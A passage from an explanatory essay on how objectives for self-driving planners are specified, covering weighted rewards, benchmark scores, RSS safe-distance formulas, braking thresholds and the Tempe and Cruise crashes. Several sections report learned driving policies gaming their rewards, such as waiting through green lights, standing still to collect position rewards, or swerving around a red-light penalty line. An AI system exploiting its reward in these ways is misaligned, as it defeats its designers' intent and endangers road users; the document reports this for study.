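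Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reject lenient penalties as the solution. The penalty a learner can tolerate depends on how well it currently drives, but the crash risk people find acceptable does not. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. They had not tested either remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

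### Pricing everything in money

Designers tune weights partly because they have no principled way to compare a metre of progress with a unit of jerk. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every attribute in money, so that designers can add them without weights. They knew of no one who had used such an objective for driving, but found some of the necessary prices easier to obtain than they expected.

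Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay 116 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay 11.6 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value in 2020.

Suppose the designer values a passenger's time at 20 dollars an hour. A minute is then worth about 33 cents, and

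0.33 dollars ÷ 11.6 million dollars ≈ 2.9 in 100 million

The car should accept up to that much extra risk of death to save a minute. Doubling the value placed on a life halves the acceptable risk. In a fleet that makes a million trips a day, saving a minute on each trip at exactly this level of risk would cause about ten more deaths a year and save time worth about $122 million.

Stating the price openly lets people dispute it, which they can hardly do with a collision weight of −10. But adding up money ignores who gains and who loses. The passenger saves time, while a pedestrian may bear the risk. If the car's objective priced a wealthy passenger's time at 200 dollars an hour, the car would accept ten times as much risk to the same pedestrian. Similarly, treating a traffic fine as a cost turns a prohibition into a fee that a passenger in a hurry might gladly pay. Non-fatal injuries and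 the fear a passenger feels when the car brakes late also need their own prices.

The calculation also requires implausibly precise risk estimates. An error of one in a million in the estimated risk of death counts as much as 11.60 dollars, or 35 minutes of the passenger's time. The car's ordinary errors in predicting what a cyclist will do could easily outweigh the time saved by any manoeuvre.

### Compromises that no weights can select

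A weighted sum will never select some reasonable options, whatever weights the designer picks. Suppose the car can squeeze past the delivery van quickly, wait behind it, or creep past with moderate clearance. Each option gets a score out of ten for speed and for clearance.

| | Speed | Clearance | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
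| Squeeze past | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Creep past | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Creeping past never gets the highest score, whatever the weights. If the weights are w and 1 − w, squeezing scores 10w and waiting scores 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, which is more than creeping past scores. Yet many people would choose to creep past, since it neither strands the passengers nor frightens the delivery driver.

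If only long-run averages matter, the weighted sum is right to reject the compromise of creeping past. A car that squeezed past half the vans it met and waited behind the rest would average 5 for speed and 5 for clearance, and both scores are higher than those for creeping past. But a delivery driver whom the car nearly hits doesn't benefit from the space it gave someone else.

The designer can make the compromise win by changing the formula. If the weights are equal and the objective penalises the square of each shortfall from ten, squeezing and waiting each get a penalty of 100, while creeping past gets 36 + 36 = 72. The designer then has to justify squaring the shortfalls as well as the weights. Knox and colleagues raise a related doubt about adding goals together when success requires meeting several at once, such as arriving and not crashing. The designer could instead rank the goals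 by priority, but that has its own difficulties.

### Multiplying penalties instead of adding them

Like the NAVSIM formula introduced earlier, many current benchmarks multiply the score by the most serious penalties instead of adding them. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that only the added terms, such as comfort and progress, can then make up for one another. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) still uses NAVSIM's default weights.

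nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, has a similar score, which Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, set out. Its multipliers cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction, and whether the car makes progress at all. They multiply a weighted average:

(5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed-limit compliance + 2 × comfort) ÷ 16

Multiplying by zero works like an infinite penalty when the car is certain to crash. But crashes are usually uncertain, and both benchmarks average their scores over many scenes, so the penalty for a crash is finite again. In NAVSIM, waiting behind the delivery van scored 7/12. A planner that drives perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashes in the other five also averages 7/12. NAVSIM's score passes the second of the eight checks, since waiting beats a certain crash, but its indifference point is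 five crashes in twelve scenes.

The second version of NAVSIM lowers the crash rate at which driving scores no better than waiting. Its weighted average, written out in *Vault* (2026), adds lane keeping and a second comfort term and divides by 16. A waiting car with full marks for everything but progress now scores 11/16, the same average as a car that crashes in five of sixteen scenes and gets full marks in the rest. In nuPlan, by contrast, a car that stays stuck when it could move scores zero for making progress, which makes its total zero, the same as for an at-fault crash.

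Researchers designed these scores to rank planners that already drive well, and good planners rarely collide in the tests. But teams also train planners to maximise the NAVSIM score (see the previous section), and the trade-offs in that score then affect how the car drives.

Defining the multipliers involves further choices. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM counts a collision as the car's fault if the car hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or makes sideways contact while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. This rule does not penalize a car that brakes sharply for no reason and is hit from behind by a moving vehicle. CARLA's benchmark does count rear-end collisions as the car's fault, according to Jaeger and colleagues. NAVSIM's collision term can also take the value ½, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes. *MORE* (2026) explains that collisions with static objects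 get a smaller penalty, so hitting a static object is treated as half as bad as hitting a person.

Benchmarks can reward opposite behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan's score has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

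### One reward for finishing the route

Jaeger and colleagues tried to remove most of the weights. They compared their design with Roach, an earlier system whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. Roach rewards the car for travelling at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, so some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. Many of them later stopped doing this, but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

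The summed reward also worked poorly in larger training runs. When the researchers quadrupled the amount of simulated driving used for each update to the network, which normally makes learning steadier, Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car did not drive at all, because it received high rewards for its position and heading while standing still.

Their replacement, CaRL, pays only for progress along the route:

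reward at each step = percentage of route completed in that step × soft penalties − T

Soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. With this reward, the same increase in batch size raised the driving score from 21 to 38, and a run with 300 million samples reached 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios that a real car would not have.

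CaRL fails the second check. A complete route is worth 100 points, so a halfway crash scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty, T, low so that early in training the car does not lose points for starting to drive. Yet the trained car had far fewer collisions than Roach. Its rate of hitting vehicles was 0.36, compared with Roach's 2.42, and its rate of hitting pedestrians was 0.01, compared with 0.45. The prospect of losing the points for the rest of the route was enough to teach it a good deal of care. Fewer points remain to be lost as the trip goes on, so a car that crashes with 2 per cent of the route left loses only 3 points.

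The design has fewer weights than a typical weighted sum, but other numbers also set the trade-offs between goals. At 4 kilometres per hour over the limit the car receives half its normal progress reward, and at 8 over it receives nothing. A brief violation of the time-to-collision limit halves its reward for the next 500 simulator steps. The reward has no term for time because the learning method already penalises delay by discounting later rewards by 1 per cent a step. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

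For nuPlan, the researchers made 60 per cent of the reward a bonus for surviving. Scenes there last only 15 seconds, and without the bonus a car that had finished its route had no incentive to keep avoiding collisions, so policies drove aggressively. The researchers also trained a version with a reward that added together progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in nuPlan's own 5:5:4:2 ratio. It scored about 2.5 points higher on nuPlan and became the first purely learned planner to beat the best rule-based one in both of nuPlan's traffic modes. In preliminary experiments, the same kind of reward made driving in CARLA worse because cars again learned to stand still. The researchers advise against using this kind of reward in general.

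### Training on many sets of weights

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, left the choice of weights until after training. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulated town and learn by interacting. Each road user has its own randomly drawn weights for collisions, comfort, red lights, lane position and other terms, which the policy receives as an input. As a result, some simulated drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. None can see the others' weights, so each must learn to handle whatever the others do.

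After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the policy could drive in any of these styles without further training. It beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and a third benchmark, Waymax, without using any human driving data. When the researchers set every driver's weights to favour safety, the simulated cars travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours the policy because all the other drivers in the test were careful copies of it, and the simulator gave it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly.

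Someone still has to choose the weights before the car drives on a real road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning them until the policy matches an ideal recorded driver, so the choice of driver determines the weights. The advantage is that an operator can change the weights without retraining the policy. Other researchers let passengers change them by speaking to the car.

The weights don't determine every trade-off. The training method discounts later rewards, so a simulated car could lose more reward by waiting at a long red light than by running it. The researchers capped red lights at ten seconds so that cars with a strong red-light penalty would never learn that running one earns more reward. The trained policy then generalised to longer lights in the benchmarks.

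Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. Their simulated cars earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, which they reached roughly every five seconds at the speed limit. The penalty for hitting another vehicle was C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. For testing, the researchers set this and every other weight to its maximum. A car that collided at 10 metres per second then lost 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving at the speed limit. It also lost the rewards it would have earned later. Since only ratios matter, raising all the weights together does not make a car as careful as possible.

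Their results also show that the exact weight sometimes matters little. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no difference. Collisions depended on both cars. In 49 per cent of them, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1. A high collision weight could not fully protect a car from another with a low weight.

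The worst failures came from omissions in the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and going round the end of the line. The reward also had no term for giving way. When two cars approached a junction, the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although the other had a yield line in front of it. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one of 63 scenarios.

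*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise rewards may fail to coordinate safely with people. A small amount of human driving data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of it to self-play on 100 maps cut the at-fault collision rate in one test from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, though self-play on 10,000 maps without human data had an even lower rate of 3.2 per cent.

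Sisask and colleagues think they could close the red-light loophole with an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. Giving way is harder to handle, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a line and so have no attribute to weight.

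## Setting safe distances and deciding when to brake

In a weighted sum, saving enough time can make up for some extra risk of a crash. In principle, a hard limit takes safety out of this trade-off, because the planner discards every trajectory that breaks the limit and uses speed and comfort only to choose among the rest.

The best-known hard limit for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted a mathematical proof of safety because they doubted that test driving could ever show that a car was safe enough. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating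 that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

Under RSS, a car should never cause a crash and should leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. No one can prove that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited, and express each rule mathematically.

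### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting anyone from behind requires a car to keep a minimum gap from the car in front. If the front car brakes hard without warning, the rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. The gap must be large enough that the rear car can still brake and stop behind the place where the front car stopped.

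A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v needs v ÷ b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v ÷ 2, so it travels v² ÷ 2b. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers, minus the distance the front car covers:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ, its maximum acceleration during that time is a, and its minimum braking afterwards is b. The front car's maximum braking is B. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

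The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Term | Meaning | Metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Metres if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vρ | Travel at the present speed before braking starts | 15.0 | 15.0 |
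| ½aρ² | Extra travel from speeding up | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b | Braking distance from the new speed, 31.5 m/s | 124.0 | 82.7 |
| − u² ÷ 2B | Front car's braking distance | −56.3 | −56.3 |
| d | Smallest safe gap | about 83 | about 42 |

RSS also prescribes what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. The proof that this prevents collisions works by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap, and whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car is stationary. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks, so it covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a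 computer-checked proof that the car-following rule prevents collisions in its model of two moving cars.

The original formula can miss a collision because it compares only the places where the cars come to rest. That is enough when the front car has the better brakes, but Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study that Mobileye's owner Intel funded and co-wrote, that a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose that in the example above the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The rear car's stopping distance is much shorter, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car is faster than the front car for the first second or so, and the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres before their speeds match. The study added a second formula for such cases.

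RSS has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, which applies when a car crosses the centre line to pass the delivery van. Both cars must be able to stop before they meet, and the car on the wrong side must brake harder. In this example, each car travels at 10 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the oncoming car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the passing car at 6, the smallest safe distance is about 44 metres. If the pass takes three seconds, the gap between the cars shrinks by another 60 metres, so the car should pull out only if the road is clear for at least 104 metres.

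### How the assumptions bring the trade-off back

Changing one assumption in the table, how hard the rear car brakes, halves the gap from 83 metres to 42. Whoever chooses that number is weighing speed against safety, even though the formula doesn't do so explicitly. In a lane full of identical 4.5-metre cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the larger gap lets through about 1,230 cars an hour and the smaller one about 2,330. For comparison, the two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres at this speed.

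The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If worn tyres or a wet road limit it to 4, a rear car that keeps a 42-metre gap will, in the worst case, hit the stationary front car at about 18 metres per second. A designer who wants the car to brake gently for comfort, even when the driver ahead makes an emergency stop, has to assume a low value for b and accept a longer gap.

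The front car's maximum braking involves a similar choice because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the rear car cannot know it. Assuming a higher value makes the proof apply to more real situations but makes the car drive more cautiously. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap in the first column grows from 83 to 139 metres. They conclude that regulators should set these numbers, with different values for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads.

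Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. The gap ranged from 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind a front car with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip. A typical dry-road combination gave about 40 metres. No single gap suits all conditions, since one that is safe on an icy hill would be far too long on a dry summer road.

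They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a flat, dry motorway or a road with patches of ice, and calculating the gap for the worst case within each. The car is then provably safe under RSS as long as it has correctly identified the region it is in. The uncertainty is now about which region applies, and the software can estimate that from forecasts, maps and context. For example, the car can't always assume that there is a child behind every parked vehicle, because traffic would never move, but a ball rolling into the street could move the car into a region that assumes a child will follow.

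*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes a way to derive assumptions about other road users from recorded traffic. But the data give a range of behaviour, and someone still has to choose the cutoff. Koopman and colleagues argue that treating such a cutoff as a true worst case "simply buries the problem". If one emergency stop in a thousand involves harder braking than the assumed maximum, the proof does not cover that stop.

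### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

The industry has agreed on some of what a safety model must cover. In 2022 IEEE, an international association of engineers, issued standard 2846. According to the working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions, for each of a set of traffic scenarios, about what other road users might foreseeably do. Developers must take these assumptions into account in their safety models. RSS is one such model, but the standard does not require it.

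The standard leaves most numerical values for others to set. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine. IEEE (2024) followed the standard with recommended practice 3321, on how to find and check suitable values. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and following it does not guarantee that the car as a whole will be safe.

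It also doesn't guarantee that two cars that follow it will be safe together. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that it doesn't prescribe a test of conformity or how the self-driving car itself should behave. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, and another builds a car that brakes at 8. The first manufacturer's car follows at 23 metres if it brakes at 6 itself and the other numbers are as before. If the second manufacturer's car makes an emergency stop, the first can hit it at a relative speed of about 11 metres per second. Both manufacturers considered how hard other cars might brake, but they chose incompatible values.

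Testing every new car against a few reference cars does not guarantee that the new cars are safe with each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where two points count as safe with each other if they are within a set distance. Two points can each be within that distance of a reference point but on opposite sides of it, which puts them up to twice that distance apart. A regulator therefore needs a stricter test than safety with the reference cars. Li and colleagues also prove that publishing more reference cars makes it harder for a new car to be safe with all of them, but increases the number of designs that are sure to be safe with each other.

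### How sure the car must be before it brakes

RSS also assumes that the car knows where the other vehicle is. In practice, the software often has to decide whether to brake based on doubtful evidence of an obstacle, such as a faint radar return that could be a person or a plastic bag.

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Braking for nothing costs C_false, failing to brake for a real hazard costs C_miss, and a correct decision costs nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

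p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore brake even when there is a 99.8 per cent chance that nothing is there.

This seems reasonable for one detection but causes trouble when doubtful detections are common. Suppose the software makes 20 such detections an hour, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. All of them exceed the threshold, so the car brakes hard every three minutes. On average, it brakes for one real hazard and 499 false alarms every 25 hours. Few passengers would put up with this, even though the formula favours braking because the false alarms carry a total penalty of 499, compared with 1,000 for missing the hazard.

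Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous. With a lorry close behind, a false alarm might carry a penalty of 10 instead of 1. The threshold for braking then rises to about 1 per cent, and the same car should ignore all 20 detections. An objective that gives every false alarm the same penalty will get one of these situations wrong. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires better perception.

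Two refinements matter for what follows. Braking may be too late to prevent a collision but still make it less severe. If it prevents a share s of the harm, the threshold becomes

C_false ÷ (C_false + s × C_miss)

Even if braking would prevent only half the harm, the threshold for braking is about a 0.2 per cent chance that the hazard is real. Late braking is therefore nearly always worthwhile if the hazard is probably real.

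The braking threshold also depends on whether a human can take over. If a safety driver would catch 99 per cent of the hazards that the software ignores, the expected harm from a miss falls from 1,000 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, so the software can ignore many doubtful detections. But if the driver looks elsewhere a third of the time and misses every hazard then, the threshold should be about 0.3 per cent, so a designer who relies on the driver has to know how attentive the driver is.

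### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

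| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
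| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; too late to steer round; one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ended; sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | Operator took the steering wheel |

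Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded its record of her steady movement across the road and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not programmed to anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, and could have predicted this only by tracking a pedestrian continuously. Yet operators regularly encountered people crossing this way and were trained for it.

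By the time the software recognised that a collision was imminent, the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 metres per second squared or jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

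After the second was up, if the car could still avoid the collision within the same limits on braking and jerk, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, which is equivalent to setting s to zero in the formula above whenever the car cannot avoid the collision. The car's speed fell slightly during the delay because it was already slowing for a planned right turn, not because it was responding to Herzberg.

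The speeds in the NTSB table allow a rough estimate of how much these rules raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within its jerk limit of 5, it would have hit her at about 56 kilometres per hour instead of 63. If it had also had the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37, with roughly a third of the kinetic energy of the actual impact. On these figures, the slow build-up of braking mattered more than the one-second delay.

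Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its self-driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so they probably overstate the system's performance. However, a British research organisation's track test with a crash dummy also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed.

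All of this left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing them.

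#### Where the preliminary report differs

Many accounts of the crash rely on the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which describes the braking differently from the final report. The preliminary report put the decision that emergency braking was necessary at 1.3 seconds before impact, while the final report put it at 1.2 seconds. The preliminary report also gave Uber's explanation that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018). The final report describes a one-second delay, after which the system would brake firmly if that would prevent the collision and sound an alert if it would not. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

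Fortune (2018) correctly concluded from the preliminary report that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. But Uber's own system also limited hard braking, for a different reason.

#### Which part was a specification error

The first section's test for a specification error is to imagine the same scene without any other errors. The software detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. If it had recognized then that she was walking into the car's path, braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time, and the emergency rules would not have applied. The crash therefore began with errors of perception and prediction, including the software's failure to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

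In the last 1.2 seconds, by contrast, the software had detected that a collision was imminent, and it responded as its designers intended. Its rule against braking hard just to soften an impact was a specification error, because almost anyone would prefer a slower collision to a faster one. The one-second delay is harder to judge. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system that is still under development and produces false alarms. But the delay was a poor choice when the person it relied on might not be watching and received no warning.

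The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The list does not name the braking rules, but the NTSB found separately that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

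After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and kept Volvo's system switched on. The new software also kept an object's history when its classification changed, and predicted that some pedestrians would cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, where needless braking is less dangerous than at the 72 kilometres per hour it had allowed in Tempe.

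Rear-end collisions may help explain why Uber worried about needless braking. Its test cars were in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB report does not give the number of those 25 that followed an unnecessary stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

Self-driving cars are usually designed to stop when they cannot continue normally. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. A 2018 Arizona order, which the NTSB quotes, defines it as a "reasonably safe state" after a failure of the driving system and gives a complete stop as its example. Whether a stop is reasonably safe depends on where the car stops and how it gets there.

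In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. In a notice recalling 950 vehicles the following month, Cruise explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

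The human driver caused the first impact, and the robotaxi's software caused the dragging. Its immediate error was perceptual, as it misjudged the kind of collision and did not recognise that someone was under the car. But the default action made that error much more harmful. A rule to stay still after any collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging despite the misjudgement. That rule would also add risk in some cases, though, since a car that has been in a minor collision on a motorway may be safer on the shoulder.

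Reports in 2026 describe cars that stopped where they should not have. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matches a fatal crash in Mesa, Arizona, to a report Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator. At about 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, a pickup truck hit a Tesla Model 3 from behind on a freeway and killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla's filing lists the car as stopped in a freeway lane with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". The weather was clear, and the filing noted no unusual road conditions. A few weeks earlier, a similar crash had killed the driver of a stationary Model 3 on a Florida interstate.

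These Teslas had driver assistance, which requires constant supervision by a person, so they were not self-driving cars like robotaxis. The public records do not establish why they stopped, and *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons. The software may have braked for something that was not there or halted the car because the driver had stopped responding, or the driver may have stopped it. The reporting rule covers any crash in which driver assistance was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact, so a filing does not by itself show that the software stopped the car. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further filings with heavy redactions. Those filings add to the number of deaths with driver assistance engaged, but they are evidence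 of more unexplained stops only if the cars turn out to have been stationary.

Whatever the cause in Mesa, a stationary car on a fast road is a serious hazard. A driver going 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. At night, that driver may not realise in time that the car ahead is stationary. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be responsible for the collision, but that doesn't protect the people in the stationary car.

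Pulling over is safer on such a road, provided that the shoulder is clear, the sensors on that side work and nobody is against or beneath the car. A car that has just lost a camera or hit something it cannot identify may be unable to tell whether all this is true. Koopman and colleagues propose that a car forced outside the conditions it was designed for should usually stop, but that designers could write more specific responses for failures they had foreseen. Cruise's designers had foreseen collisions and given the car different responses to different kinds, but it applied the wrong one and pulled over.

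## Ranking the goals by priority

A priority order lets the car break a less important rule to keep a more important one. This helps when every available movement breaks a rule, because hard limits alone give the planner no guidance in that case. Ranking the rules also seems to spare the designer from choosing weights.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rulebook, a set of rules ordered by priority. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and used rulebooks on its cars. Each rule is a function that gives every trajectory a number, which is 0 if the trajectory complies and larger for worse violations. One rule can outrank another, or the two can rank equally. A rulebook can also leave their relative priority unspecified, in which case the order is called partial.

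Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When the rules are ranked in a single line from top to bottom, this gives a lexicographic order, in which the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie.

When two rules have equal rank, a gain on one never makes up for a loss on the other, so a trajectory has to be at least as good as another on both rules to be preferred to it.

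### Why each rule measures the violation

Suppose the limit is 45 kilometres per hour and the rule gives 0 to a car that always stays below it and 1 to any other. A car that has to speed up to escape a runaway lorry then scores 1 whether it reaches 50 or 90. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. As with clearance, the choice of measure can change which trajectory ranks higher.

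For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car with this rule brakes even when it cannot avoid the collision, which Uber's software in Tempe was not designed to do. Censi and colleagues also treat no outcome as infeasible, so the car always has a least bad option.

### The delivery van under four rules

One of their examples closely resembles the delivery van. It has four rules:

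- Blockage is 1 if the obstacle stops the car from getting past.
- Lane keeping is 1 if the car crosses the lane boundary.
- Clearance is 1 if the car comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance.
- Path length is the length of the trajectory.

| | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
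| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

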